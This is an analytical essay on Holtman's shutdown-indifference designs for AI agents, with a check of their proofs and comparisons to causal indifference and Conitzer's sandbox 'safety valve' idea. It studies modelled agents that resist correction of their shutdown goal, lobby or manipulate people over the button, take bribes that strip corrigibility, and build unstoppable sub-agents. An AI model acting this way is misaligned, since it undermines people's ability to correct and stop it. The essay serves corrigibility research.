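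## Keeping the shutdown behaviour in the agent and in what it builds

After people press the shutdown button, the agent still needs the goal of stopping, working machinery to carry out that goal, and control over any other machines it has built. Soares and colleagues' desideratum 4 covers the goal and the other machines, but their own construction failed it completely. Holtman's 2019 paper claims to satisfy desideratum 4 and adds a sixth desideratum about the machinery. A theorem covers the agent's own reward function and an extra penalty protects the machinery, but for many sub-agents Holtman offers only an expectation about how advanced agents will behave.

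### A reward function that the agent can lose

In the 2015 model, the agent's goal isn't part of the world the agent acts in. Holtman calls this kind of goal "Platonic". No event in the model can damage the goal, so the best plan includes no effort to protect it. Holtman attributes part of the 2015 failure to this choice of model.

The choice limits what the balancing term can subtract. The 2015 model cannot separate what the agent will do after the button is pressed from what it would have done with its proper goal intact. Its balancing term therefore subtracts the shutdown value that the agent actually expects, which cancels any damage to that value.

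Holtman's model can represent changes to the agent's stored reward function, because a state rx includes the stored function r. The balancing term subtracts V(R_S, R_S x), which describes an agent with R_S in memory, even if the real agent has a different function in memory by then. Holtman also cites a 2016 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that agents which judge the future by their present reward function have an incentive to keep their successors' reward functions equivalent to their own. It isn't obvious that this result extends to R_S, because R_S doesn't affect the agent's rewards until somebody presses the button.

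### The proof that the agent protects R_S

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses, before the shutdown button is pressed, between two actions that differ only in their effect on its stored function, R. One action leaves R unchanged, and the other replaces it with R^Δ, whose shutdown part, R_S^Δ, differs materially from R_S. The immediate rewards are equal, so the choice depends on the value that the current function, R, assigns to each successor.

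Holtman expands both values up to the first states in which somebody has just pressed the button. Until then both successors pursue the normal goal and earn the same. In a just-pressed state, R values the altered successor at

V(R_S, R_S^Δ x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x)

and the unaltered one at

V(R_S, R_S x) + V(R′_N, R′_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

The two lines differ only in their first terms, and by the definition of "materially different", the first term is smaller for the altered successor. The subtracted term is the same in both lines, so it cannot offset that reduction.

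The simulations give the same result. In step 3, Holtman lets the agent raise the reward that R_S gives for a petrol car, normally −2, without losing any production. The agent is indifferent to raising it to 0.5, because its successor would still prefer electric cars at 1 each. If the new reward would be 1 or more, the agent does not change R_S. This includes a reward of exactly 1, where the successor could build either kind of car, because the simulator assumes it would make the worse choice.

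The theorem proves that the incentive exists but not how strong it is. If the altered successor kept building petrol cars after the press, it would be worth 259.5 less at the time of the press than the unaltered one. Discounted to step 3, the loss is 170.3, so an agent certain of the press would give up as many as 85 petrol cars to prevent the change. But the agent weights this loss by the probability of a press, and if that probability is below about 1.2%, it won't give up even one car. People who rarely expect to need the button would therefore have an agent that makes little effort to keep it effective.

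The agent's calculations include an exact prediction of the button press, and this prediction affects its actions in some corner cases. Protecting R_S appears to be one of them. Holtman therefore warns that the common description of the agent as believing that nobody will ever press the button is not completely accurate.

The same incentive gives the agent a reason to stop programmers from correcting R_S. If they find a mistake before anyone has pressed the button and try to replace R_S, the correction is a harmful change by the standards of the old R_S. The button lets people change the agent's goal once, and the agent defends everything else in its reward function, including the errors. Holtman's suggestion of an R_S that accepts authorised updates would help, but the part that accepts updates would have to be right from the start.

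### The improved balancing term loses the protection

Holtman proves the result about R_S only for the original balancing term, f_c. In the appendix that introduces f_cT, the remedy for virtual self-sabotage, Holtman states that the same reasoning shows the agent will meet all six desiderata, but that reasoning does not apply to the protection of R_S.

The translation rules in f_cT apply only to R, so if the memory contains an altered function, both imagined agents pursue that function too. The table shows the effect in the car factory for a successor that keeps building petrol cars after the press.

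| Value at the press | With f_c | With f_cT |
|---|---|---|
| What the altered successor earns under R_S | −173.0 | −173.0 |
| First half of the balancing term | 173.0 | 173.0 |
| Second half, which the agent subtracts | 86.5 | −173.0 |
| Total for the altered successor | −86.5 | 173.0 |
| Total for an unaltered successor | 173.0 | 173.0 |

With f_cT, the agent expects the same utility from a successor that ignores the button as from one that obeys it. The subtracted half of the term now falls along with the real shutdown value, as it did in 2015. The tie-breaking rule would still make the agent keep R_S, but an offer of one extra petrol car would change its choice. The agent would resist an alteration that made its successor build nothing, since that would lower the first half of the term.

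One possible repair is to translate every stored function, not only R. The subtracted half would then stay at 86.5. But the imagined agents would act on R′_N or R_S whatever happened to their memory, so they would have no reason to protect it. The proof for f_cT, however, requires that they never choose an action that alters their memory.

### A condition close to the conclusion

To state the preservation condition formally, Holtman defines a set of actions called dntu(x), for "do not touch the utility". An action a belongs to the set if, for every stored function r and every possible next state sy,

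p(rx, a, sy) > 0 implies s = r.

The condition, C1, is that the agent's chosen action belongs to dntu(x) for every x.

This requirement applies even to states that the factory will never reach. It is also close to desideratum 4 itself. If C1 holds, it follows without any further theorem that the agent never replaces R_S, because replacing it is not an action in dntu(x). The proof about R_S adds a reason for the agent to behave as C1 requires, which makes C1 more plausible but does not guarantee it.

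Holtman acknowledges that the incentive to preserve a reward function gives no absolute guarantee, and that some version of C1 seems unavoidable. Whether C1 holds in practice would depend partly on how robustly engineers build the agent and partly on the society around it. Robustness is an ordinary engineering matter, and nobody could reasonably expect an agent to keep a goal that an army is determined to erase. But the paper's checklist counts the successor half of desideratum 4 as met because the incentive exists. This is a weaker standard than the one the equalities meet for desiderata 1 and 5.

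C1 covers only the reward function. The agent has no reason to protect the rest of its compute core, because in its model nothing can damage that part. For example, the model cannot represent a successor that keeps R intact but has a discount factor near zero, and so cares only about the next step. Holtman suggests a definition that would move more of the machinery into the world, and states that the same design and proofs would be possible, but does not work this out. The existing proofs do not cover tampering that corrupts the core's software, the kind of damage that ends the polka-dot robot story.

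The 2020 design returns to keeping its container reward function outside the world. Holtman notes that leaving out a mathematical treatment of preservation shortened the definitions and proofs.

### The Weasel and the Cat

Holtman uses two imaginary animals to show how C1 can fail. One, the Unstoppable Weasel, chews through the core's wiring, and no action can stop it, so dntu(x) is empty and C1 is false.

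The Bribal Cat is more informative because the agent can refuse its bribe. Just before step 3, the Cat offers to create some petrol cars if the agent removes its own balancing term. The agent foresees that its successor will then lobby to postpone the button press. At a lobbying power of 0.6, the agent refuses a bribe of 4 cars but accepts a bribe of 6.

A small bribe is enough because the agent places no value on being indifferent. Under its present reward function, a later button press is neither better nor worse than an earlier one. The successor is worse by that function because it wastes production. In the simulation, the successor lobbies in steps 4 to 8 and makes one fewer car in each step. Discounted to step 3, those five cars are worth about 3.7. The simulated agent requires a slightly larger bribe than that, so accepting it probably reduces production as well. If the successor could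 lobby without making fewer cars, the agent would have almost no reason to refuse the bribe.

The agent has traded away the part of the reward function that stopped it from interfering with the button press. It has kept R_S, since the successor still builds electric cars once people press the button. The theorem about R_S doesn't rule this out, because it concerns successors that remain corrigible.

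Because the agent knows that the Cat is coming, the bribe also affects what it does beforehand. At a lobbying power of 1.5 and a bribe of 6 cars, it lobbies for an *earlier* button press in steps 1 and 2, then accepts the bribe in step 3, and people press the button at the end of that step. This leaves the successor no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman finds it very encouraging that an agent facing a successful attack tries to limit the damage, as judged by its original standards. But those standards concern cars, and the agent limits the damage here by manipulating people into pressing the button. Holtman leaves open whether a clever attacker could exploit this behaviour.

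A direct way to make the agent harder to bribe is to subtract 10,000 whenever its stored reward function changes. The agent then refuses a bribe of 5,004 petrol cars but accepts 5,006. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty adds 5,000 cars to the number that was needed to bribe the agent before.

Large penalties have their own drawbacks. The agent will spend up to the penalty times the probability of losing its function, so with a high enough penalty it would divert a lot of resources into defences against giant meteorites. It also becomes easier to threaten. In Holtman's example, an attacker demands two cars and threatens to modify the reward function if the agent refuses. The two cars are worth 4, so with a penalty of 10,000 the agent hands them over whenever it gives the threat a chance above 0.04%. By choosing the size of the penalty, the designer still has to decide how much an agent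 should give up to stay stoppable, which was the open question in 2015 (defect 5).

Holtman also suggests rewarding the agent for raising an alarm when it expects to lose its reward function. Even without that reward, an agent might call for help if doing so made the attack less likely to succeed. Proving anything about such cases would require a weaker kind of theorem, perhaps that two agents act alike until one of them loses its reward function, rather than always. Holtman found no existing theory of this kind in a brief search and left the problem open.

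### Machinery that only shutdown needs

The balancing term treats damage to machinery differently from damage to the stored goal function. The stored function is part of r, and the subtracted half of f_c ignores changes to it. The electric assembly line is part of x, the rest of the world, and both the real future and the subtracted one start from the same x, so if the line breaks, both lose the same amount.

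Holtman tests this with a process that will disable electric production at step 10. The agent can prevent it in step 3 by giving up one petrol car. People press the button after step 6 as usual, so without that action the factory makes electric cars for only three more steps. At the press, the agent's calculation is:

| | Machinery saved | Machinery lost |
|---|---|---|
| Real electric cars after the press | 86.5 | 27.1 |
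| Balancing term | 173.0 − 86.5 = 86.5 | 173.0 − 27.1 = 145.9 |
| Total | 173.0 | 173.0 |

The agent won't give up a single car to save sixteen steps of electric production. This is the same as defect 1 of the 2015 construction. An agent without a balancing term saves the machinery because it expects to need that machinery later.

Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators needed to make shutdown "minimally successful". The penalty that is meant to achieve this is

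g_c(rx, sy) = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < τ, and 0 otherwise,

with the threshold τ set to 5. This penalty is the extra term that turns R_N into R′_N.

The penalty has to work indirectly, because the machinery would fail at step 10, after people have pressed the button and R′_N has stopped setting the agent's rewards. R′_N still sets the value of the imagined petrol future in the first half of the balancing term. In that future the penalty applies from step 10 to step 25, which lowers the value at the press by about 59,000. The agent gives up one car in step 3 to avoid this loss. The penalty does not depend on when people press the button, so Holtman concludes that it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

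The agent is still indifferent to losses above the threshold. A fault that halved electric production would leave at least 5 electric cars in every step, even the last, so the penalty would never apply and the agent would not give up one petrol car to prevent the fault. Raising τ helps only up to a point, because even an undamaged factory can make only 10 electric cars in the last step, and a threshold above 10 would penalise the agent whatever it did. With this penalty, the agent will give up almost anything, even thousands of cars, to protect shutdown up to a fixed minimum, but nothing to protect it further.

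Nayebi's later design also relies on a separate term, which penalises the assistant for changing the chance that its off-switch works. In both designs, the incentive to keep shutdown possible comes from an explicit addition to the agent's goal, not from indifference.

### A second assembly line

Holtman treats sub-agents as machines that the agent can build. In the simulation, the agent can interrupt production to build a second line that makes only petrol cars, controlled by a sub-agent. One kind of sub-agent halts one step after receiving a stop signal from the main agent. The other kind cannot process the signal and goes on making petrol cars forever. Both take the same resources to build.

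| Main agent | Line it builds | When it sends the stop signal |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing term | Stoppable | In the step before the press |
| f_c alone | Either | After the press, if the line can stop |
| f_c with the penalty g_c | Stoppable | After the press |

The agent with f_c alone is indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one, for the same reason that it neglects machinery. With an unstoppable line, the factory makes 10 electric cars and 10 unwanted petrol cars per step after the press, for a total of −86.5 under R_S. With a stoppable line, it makes unwanted petrol cars only in the first step, for a total of 66.5. The balancing term offsets this difference, so both choices come to 346.0, the value of running two petrol lines.

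The tie depends on the two sub-agents requiring equal resources. If adding the stop function took as much work as building one petrol car, the agent with f_c alone would build the unstoppable line, as the 2015 agent did with the software for its heavy machinery. The new balancing term therefore does not solve the problem of sub-agents. Any progress in this simulation comes from g_c, which penalises the unstoppable line for pushing the value available under R_S below 5.

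That protection also ends at the threshold. An unstoppable line that made two petrol cars per step would reduce the reward for electric production from 10 to 6 per step. The penalty would never apply, so the agent would again choose whichever sub-agent was easier to build.

Even when the agent builds a stoppable line, it waits until after the button press to send the signal. This delay lets the line make another 10 petrol cars, a loss of 20 under R_S. The agent without a balancing term avoids this loss by sending the signal a step early. The same delay might matter much more in a chemical plant.

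### The engine factory

None of the agents in the simulations handles a further case, in which the sub-agent makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so the engines do not lower its total, and neither R_S nor g_c gives the agent any reason to include a stop function. Desideratum 4 still applies to sub-agents that work on components.

Holtman considers adding a penalty for any unstoppable sub-agent that the agent has created. This would require definitions of "sub-agent originally created by the agent" and "stopped" that leave as few loopholes as possible, and Soares and colleagues had already found "stopped" hard to define.

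Another proposal is to arrange the market so that components with built-in stop functions are always cheaper. Even a small subsidy could reverse an indifferent agent's choice, because the agent gains nothing from an unstoppable sub-agent except the saving in resources. But the proposal works only if buying components is easier than making them, and the paper is about agents that may be able to design and build almost anything.

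The paper finally relies on what Holtman calls an emergent incentive, one that nobody programmed but that follows from the agent's other goals. In an unpredictable world, an agent can't be sure which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it should prefer sub-agents that it can stop and redirect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the factory will need a different engine, in which case an unstoppable engine line would waste 50. Being able to stop the line is then worth 10 to the agent, so it will include a stop function that takes 5 to add. If the chance is only 5%, the stop function is worth 2.5 and the agent leaves it out.

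This is a sensible expectation about many agents, but it only weakly supports a safety requirement. The incentive shrinks as the agent gets better at predicting its needs, and the all-knowing agent in the simulations would have no incentive of this kind. The press doesn't add to the incentive, because the balancing term stops the agent from taking the press into account when it chooses which kind of sub-agent to build.

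A stop function that serves the agent's purposes may not serve those of the people at the button. The main agent controls that function, and once the button is pressed, it pursues R_S. R_S gives engines a value of zero, so the agent would have no reason to spend any effort telling the engine line to stop.

From then on, Holtman assumes that this incentive is enough to satisfy desideratum 4. A few pages later, the paper's checklist cites the same discussion as having shown that all likely agents of this type will have the incentive. In the discussion, Holtman argues only that they can be expected to have it, which is a weaker and more accurate claim.

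### Preparing for both instructions

Carey and Everitt's formal model makes the missing incentive easy to see. An AI system makes a first decision, a human either requests shutdown or does not, and the system makes a second decision. A separate variable, S, records whether the system *and any sub-agents* have shut down. A system that built an unstoppable machine with its first decision may be unable to shut that machine down with its second, even if it is willing to.

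For the 2015 form of utility indifference, the proof shows that the system shuts down on request if several conditions hold. One condition is that some way of obeying still exists after any first decision it might make. In effect, this assumes that the system has not built anything it cannot stop. Another condition is that shutting the system down never leaves people worse off than a neutral outcome. This excludes a system that has made itself indispensable, for instance by running an electricity network that would fail without it.

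Even then, the guarantee covers only requests that can arise under the system's own policy. Carey and Everitt call this weak, because a person might also make a request in a situation where the model predicts none.

Holtman's 2019 paper has been grouped with the other indifference methods, which are criticised for neglecting shutdown equipment and allowing unstoppable sub-agents. That criticism is accurate for the agent with f_c alone, but it leaves out the protection of R_S and the penalty g_c, although g_c covers only part of the gap.

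A variant called causal indifference, which they credit to the researcher Jessica Taylor, does better. The system picks the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)].

The system evaluates its plan once as though someone had set the instruction to "continue" and once as though someone had set it to "shut down", and adds the results. Since the instruction comes from outside in both cases, the system gains nothing by influencing it. But R_S now counts in the first decision. In the 2015 heavy machinery example, software that halts on command scores 9.99 + 0 = 9.99 and software that does not halt scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the system writes the software that halts.

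Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference leads to full obedience if at least one obedient policy exists and the system's best policies leave people able to judge when to ask for shutdown and don't make shutdown harmful. They acknowledge that causal indifference gives the system no reason to inform people properly. The engine loophole is closed only because S is defined to include all sub-agents, and someone would still have to write that definition, which Holtman found difficult.

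The system also has to treat shutdown as very important. In the proof, R_S subtracts an amount k if the shutdown is incomplete, and k must exceed twice the best possible normal value divided by the probability that a disobedient policy fails to shut down. If the best normal value is 10 and some policy fails once in a thousand requests, k has to be above 20,000. Removing that chance of failure is then worth more than 20 to the system, so it would abandon its entire normal task to remove it, even if a shutdown request was very unlikely. Soares and colleagues had rejected preserving shutdown "at all costs" for this reason.

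## What a careful check of the proofs would require

Anyone who wants to rely on Holtman's theorems has to check whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions, whether the formal statements match the desiderata as stated in English, and whether a real machine could satisfy the assumptions. Published criticism has mostly addressed the second and third questions, but the written proofs also contain mistakes and gaps. The main theorems still hold, though in some places they need an extra assumption or a different argument.

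### An index that should count down

The 2020 paper first proves S1 for agents that act for a fixed number of steps. Definition 17 in its appendix gives the value of a state s with n + 1 steps left as

V(n + 1, s) = max over actions a of E[ R(s, s′) + γ V(n, s′) ],

with V(0, s) = 0. The number of steps left falls by one each time, but the reward function R stays the same throughout. For the agent with the safety layer, Holtman uses a reward function that itself depends on n:

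R_sl[n] = i(x, x′) + V_[p](n, ipx) − V_[i](n, ipx).

Under Definition 17, an agent that starts with ten steps would keep using ten-step values in its balancing term even with one step left. The proof instead replaces R_sl[n+1] with R_sl[n] whenever it moves from n + 1 steps to n.

A two-step example shows the difference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the old payload is worth 2 per step and the new one 1, and people upload the new one after the first step. With one step left, the balancing term should be 2 − 1 = 1, which makes the last step worth 1 + 1 = 2, as it would have been without the update. Under the literal definition, the balancing term uses two-step values, 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 for the old payload and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the new one, so the last step is worth 1 + 3.8 − 1.9 = 2.9.

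The surplus of 0.9 is worth 0.81 at the start, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 0.81 in reward to cause an update that would not otherwise happen. If an action caused the update but lowered the first reward from 2 to 1.5, the agent would expect 1.5 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 4.11 from it, compared with 3.8 from carrying on. An agent permanently devoted to the old payload would carry on. S1T, the finite version of S1, is therefore false under a literal reading of the definition.

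The error can also favour a later update. One example is a car factory agent that plans ten steps ahead in a factory that lasts longer than that. The surplus, discounted to the start, is 16.3 if the upload comes after step 6 and 18.2 if it comes after step 7. Lobbying in step 6 loses only 1.2, so at a lobbying power of 1 this agent would lobby for a later upload.

The repair is to let the reward function count down as well:

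V_sl(n + 1, s) = max over actions a of E[ R_sl[n+1](s, s′) + γ V_sl(n, s′) ].

The last step in the example is then worth 2, and Holtman's induction works as written. This is clearly the intended meaning, but a programmer who followed the definition instead of the proof would build an agent with a reason to influence the terminal.

### The step to an endless lifetime

Holtman extends S1 to agents that never stop by letting n grow without limit, and concludes that V_sl(ipx) = V_[i](ipx). This would mean that the agent with the safety layer values a state as an agent devoted to the *current* payload does. But the induction showed that it values the state as an agent devoted to the *previous* payload does, which is V_[p](ipx).

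Just after the upload in the car factory, V_[i] is 86.5 and V_[p] is 173.0. The agent expects 173.0, so the printed equation is wrong by exactly the balancing term. The equation would not lead to S1 either, because an agent that valued the next state by V_[i′], where i′ is the payload about to arrive, would care what people upload.

The same step has a second gap. The finite agents' balancing terms cover n steps, while the endless agent's covers all future steps, so the reward function changes as n grows. The values do converge, but this needs an argument, and Holtman treats it as a consequence of what the limit symbol means.

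A direct check avoids both problems. The value function of an endless process satisfies the Bellman equation, which is the equation of Definition 17 without the count of steps. To test whether V_[p] solves it for the agent with the safety layer, put V_[p] into the right-hand side:

max over a of E[ i(x, x′) + V_[p](ipx) − V_[i](ipx) + γ V_[p′](i′p′x′) ]

= V_[p](ipx) − V_[i](ipx) + max over a of E[ i(x, x′) + γ V_[i](i′p′x′) ]

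= V_[p](ipx) − V_[i](ipx) + V_[i](ipx)

= V_[p](ipx).

The first equality follows from taking out the two terms that don't depend on the action and using the signal condition to replace p′ with i. The second is the Bellman equation for an agent that optimizes only for i.

It remains to show that there is no other solution. Suppose two bounded functions both solve the equation, and let D be the largest difference between them. The right-hand side multiplies the values of the next states by γ, so applying it to both functions gives results that differ by at most γD. Since both functions are solutions, applying it leaves them unchanged, so D ≤ γD. If γ is below 1, D must be zero. The agent's value function is therefore V_[p]. An agent devoted to i computes the same maximum as in the second line of the calculation, so the two agents choose the same action, which is S1.

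The word "bounded" matters because an unbounded function can satisfy the equation without giving the true values. If every reward is zero, for example, the true value of every state is zero, but a function that starts at 1 and is divided by 0.9 at each step (1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on) also satisfies the equation. To exclude such solutions, Holtman's bound B on rewards has to cover every payload that anyone could upload. A terminal that accepted "k per step" for every whole number k would violate this requirement, even though each of those payloads is bounded. The terminal could meet it by rejecting payloads with a reward per step above a fixed limit. With a limit of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, no payload's value could exceed 1,000, and no single container reward could exceed 100 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,100.

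Holtman derives S2 for endless agents "in the same way", so its proof has the same fault. A similar repair works. By S1, the agent acts like one devoted to i, and by the isolation condition, the value of that goal depends only on x. It is the one bounded solution of

v(x) = max over actions a of E[ i(x, x′) + γ v(x′) ],

where P^X alone supplies the probabilities. Whoever controls the terminal does not appear in this equation, so the agent acts the same in both worlds.

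### Gaps in the 2019 proofs

The 2019 paper's definition of states has a problem. A state rx contains a reward function r, and Holtman lets r be any possible reward function. Each reward function takes whole states as inputs, including the reward functions stored in them. A set always has more real-valued functions on it than it has members, so the states cannot contain every reward function. The agent's memory could instead hold a label or a program, with a separate rule that assigns a reward function to each one. The 2020 paper avoids the problem because its payloads score only x, the part of the world outside the signals.

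The 2019 definitions also allow a discount factor of exactly 1. In a factory that never closes, both halves of the balancing term would then be infinite, and their difference would be undefined. To rule this out, the proofs need either a finite lifetime or a discount factor below 1 with bounded rewards. The simulations don't have this problem because they use a discount factor of 0.9 and a lifetime of 25 steps. The proofs also need a best action to exist. The paper's actions are all the command sequences an agent could send, and if a sequence of length n were worth 1 − 1/n, a longer one would always be better, so there would be no best action.

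A less obvious problem is that the paper defines policies and values in terms of each other. The agent picks the action with the highest value, and that value depends on the actions that it, or a successor with a different reward function, will pick later. If the lifetime is finite, one can work backwards from the last step. An infinite lifetime has no last step, and the equations can have more than one solution.

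Suppose the memory can hold either of two reward functions, A and B. By A's count, a step in which the agent keeps A is worth 1, a step in which a B-agent hands the memory back to A is worth 3, and all other steps are worth nothing. B is the mirror image. At a discount factor of 0.9, both of these patterns satisfy Holtman's equations:

- Both agents always keep their own function. The A-agent expects 10, and would get nothing by handing over.
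- Both agents always hand over. The A-agent expects 14.2, and would get only 13.8 if it kept A for one more step.

The world is the same in both patterns, but the agents preserve their reward functions in the first and never do in the second. So checking the preservation condition requires specifying both the world and the solution the agent follows.

The most serious gap is that the proof applies that condition to actions it doesn't cover. Under the condition, the agent's *chosen* action never alters its reward function. The proof uses this to delete the branches with an altered function from the evaluation of *every* action, including those the agent rejects. Suppose ordinary production is worth 20. A risky action leaves the function intact half the time, for a value of 50, and destroys it half the time, for a value of −100. The risky action is worth 25 − 50 = −25, so the agent rejects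 it and the condition holds. Once the destructive branch is deleted, the risky action scores 25, which is more than 20, so an agent using the shortened formula would choose it. Deleting a branch can cause this error only if the branch has a negative value, which is possible here because Holtman's agents can receive −2 for a petrol car and penalties of 10,000.

Restricting the shortened formula to the actions in dntu(x), which never alter the stored function, repairs it. Under the preservation condition, the best action is always in this set, so the restriction doesn't change the agent's choice. For these actions, the deleted branches have probability zero. The set is the same whichever function the agent holds. With the restriction, each agent has one fixed reward function and faces an ordinary decision process, so any solution that meets the preservation condition gives the same values.

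A single check can then replace Holtman's infinite expansions. Write V_N(x) for the value of the state to an agent that holds R′_N and V_S(x) for its value to one that holds R_S. The claim is that the corrigible agent's value is V_N until the press and in the state just after it, and V_S from then on. Before a press, the next state is either unpressed or just pressed, and the claimed value is V_N in both cases, so the Bellman equation is that of the R′_N agent. In a just-pressed state, with y as the next state, the equation gives

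max over a of E[ R_S + V_N(x) − V_S(x) + γ V_S(y) ] = V_N(x) − V_S(x) + V_S(x) = V_N(x).

After that, the rewards come from R_S. The blindness condition and C2, the condition on the reward functions, ensure that probabilities and rewards match across the three agents. The claimed function therefore solves the equation everywhere, and all three of Holtman's equalities follow.

For the improved balancing term, f_cT, Holtman omits two proofs "for brevity". One is about the value of a just-pressed state, and the other is about the agent's choices before a press. The same check supplies both proofs if V_N and V_S now stand for the two imagined agents that keep R in memory. The check does not need the blindness condition or C2, because every agent in the comparison keeps R in memory.

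The theorem that the agent protects R_S needs a tighter definition of a material change. Holtman calls a change to R_S material if it makes the successor choose actions that score lower under the old function, and then infers that the successor loses value after a press. Suppose the altered function leads to worse choices only after a press at night, but people press the button only by day. Then nothing is lost, and the agent is indifferent to the change. The theorem should require that the worse choices follow at least one press that can happen.

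Finally, somebody should give an example of a world in which the preservation condition holds, because a theorem whose conditions contradict each other would be true but would apply to nothing. A factory in which nothing can alter the memory meets the condition trivially. A better example includes an action that the agent could take but doesn't. In one such example, the car factory runs forever, lobbying is impossible and people press the button after step 6. The agent has one extra action available, which makes no cars and overwrites its function with one that rewards idleness, after which the factory stands still.

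| Function held, and state of the button | Value of carrying on | Value of overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| R′_N, at any time | 200 | 0 |
| R_S, at any time | 100 | 0 |
| R, before the press | 200 | at most 90 |
| R, just pressed | 200 | 100 |
| R, pressed earlier | 100 | 0 |

An agent that overwrote its function would still collect a balancing term of 100, which is why the last column shows 100 and 90. No agent in the table chooses to overwrite, so the preservation condition holds even though the function could change. The blindness condition and C2 also hold, because people press the button on schedule and the functions depend only on the number of cars.

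### What a proof assistant would settle

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Coq, is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that Lean passes every step to a small trusted program, its kernel, so the person writing the proof has to supply details that look trivial to a human reader.

Most of the gaps in Holtman's proofs are details of this kind. Lean would not accept V_[i] where the induction gives V_[p]. It would also reject an inductive type of world states that contains all functions on those states. A formal theorem about unique bounded values would need γ < 1 as a hypothesis, so nobody could apply it to a discount factor of 1.

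Much of the necessary mathematics already exists in formal libraries:

- *CertRL* (2020), written in Coq, covers Markov decision processes, the convergence of value iteration (a standard way to compute optimal values) and a Bellman equation for finite lifetimes. The last of these would help with the repaired S1T.
- *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) derives the Bellman equation for finite processes from first principles. It also proves that one policy is optimal in every state when the discount factor is below 1. It follows an earlier Isabelle library by Johannes Hölzl.
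- *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) adds verified methods for solving endless processes.
- *TorchLean* (2026) states in Lean that Bellman operators shrink differences between bounded value functions when the discount factor is below 1. This is the fact that the repaired proof of S1 relies on.

The 2020 design would be easier to formalise than the 2019 design. Its states and container reward function fit an ordinary decision process, and adding the number of remaining steps to the state would handle the finite version. The 2019 design needs new definitions, because the agent's behaviour depends on the function in its memory. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a formal version of either paper's proofs.

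Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the right one. According to *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, human experts have to check this because there is generally no automatic way to do it. For example, Lean would accept the three equalities of 2019 even if the variable named "button just pressed" became true when it first rained.

Whether Holtman's agent meets desiderata 2 and 3 depends on how they are worded. One could formalise them as the requirement that the agent never give up any value under R′_N in order to change the chance of a press. This follows directly from the equality for states before the press. But an agent that disables the button to make an extra tenth of a car also meets this requirement, since it gives up nothing. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to have no incentive to prevent the press. A formal version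 of that requirement would be false for Holtman's agent unless it included the engineering conditions on the button.

In the second version of the 2019 paper, Holtman added a related warning that an agent can satisfy all six desiderata and still lobby for other reasons. In the 2020 paper, Holtman says the isolation condition is surprisingly hard to translate back into unambiguous English, and takes this as a reason to doubt whether the modelled agent corresponds cleanly to anything people could build.

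### The simulator as evidence

Holtman developed the simulator, the model and the 2019 proofs together, using each to guide the others. The simulator is open source, and it produces all the runs in the 2019 paper in under two seconds on one processor core. According to Holtman, the hard part was inventing varied tests that would increase confidence in the code. In one test, he simulated the 2015 balancing term to see whether the failures that Soares and colleagues had predicted would appear, and they did.

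The runs are good evidence that the balancing term does what Holtman intended in the car factory, and many are simple enough for a reader to recalculate by hand. They are weaker evidence for the general proofs. The simulator handles only worlds with finitely many states and a finite lifetime, so it can't reveal mistakes about limits, infinite sums or equations with several solutions. It could also easily miss the indexing mistake of 2020, because in a factory that closes after step 25, a balancing term that counts too many steps adds only steps with zero value.

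The simulated agent also handles ties differently from the agent in the theorems.

One person wrote the simulator, the model and the proofs, so a single misunderstanding could affect all three. Holtman therefore called for a "clean room re-implementation" of the simulator and its scenarios, which somebody else would write from the published description without using the original code. This version could go beyond car factories by generating thousands of small random worlds and comparing the actions of the corrigible agent and the simpler agent in each. If some of those worlds kept running after the agent's last step, the comparison would soon show that Definition 17 fails when read literally, since two steps are enough to break it.

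### How far others have examined the proofs

Anonymous reviewers read the 2020 conference paper, but it states S1 and S2 without proving them. The proofs are in the longer version. Holtman thanks four researchers, including Armstrong, Carey and Everitt, for comments on drafts, but it is unclear whether any of them checked the appendix line by line. Carey and Everitt later assessed the design in print, which is a different task from checking its proofs.

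Public discussion has mostly been about the construction. A few years after the exchange with Yudkowsky and Turner, the 2019 paper got the nickname "Holtman's neglected result", and somebody asked for a technical summary because it was 35 pages long. One reader spent an hour or two on it and reduced the car factory to four actions and a countdown to the button press.

This reader argued that the penalty for losing shutdown equipment, g_c, would give the agent a reason to press the button, because the penalty changed the agent's rewards and Holtman had not adjusted the balancing term to match. Holtman replied that such an incentive would have shown up in the simulation and made the proof impossible. The reader had misread the construction, since the penalty is part of R′_N and so enters the first half of the balancing term. The simulation is the weaker part of Holtman's answer, because the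 run uses a lobbying power of 0.6 and the reader expected the problem at high lobbying powers.

Holtman accepted some blame for the paper's neglect, because it is full of dense mathematics, but was more disappointed that two later, more accessible papers had also received little attention.

A reader of the 2020 paper came closer to a real limitation. The reader objected that if the terminal does nothing in the agent's imagined future, the people in that future will notice and try to fix the robot, so the agent has a reason to avoid situations in which people use the terminal. The objection was correct, but the paper had already raised it. Holtman recognised the incentive as the one remaining from the second toy world, and pointed out that it affects even an agent with nothing left to learn.

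In a later comment, Holtman called the 2020 design correct and said it has a clear link to the 2015 criteria, which *Safely Interruptible Agents* lacks. The repaired proofs support calling the design correct, if "correct" means that S1 and S2 hold in the model.

### Assumptions in a list

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how a theorem's assumptions can be laid out for inspection, though for a different design. It develops the idea of an AI system whose main goal is to be shut down, and which helps people only if it can't achieve that. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, and a shutdown button lies just outside it. Any dangerous ability should also be enough to escape from the inner sandbox. For instance, a system that could visit any website could get out by visiting one particular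 address.

Conitzer describes each system by a list of its capabilities and assumes that for every dangerous level of capability there is a lower level such that:

- (a) any system at or above the lower level can escape from the inner sandbox;
- (b) people will try out a system between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- (c) that system will immediately escape and press the button;
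- (d) people will then stop building stronger systems.

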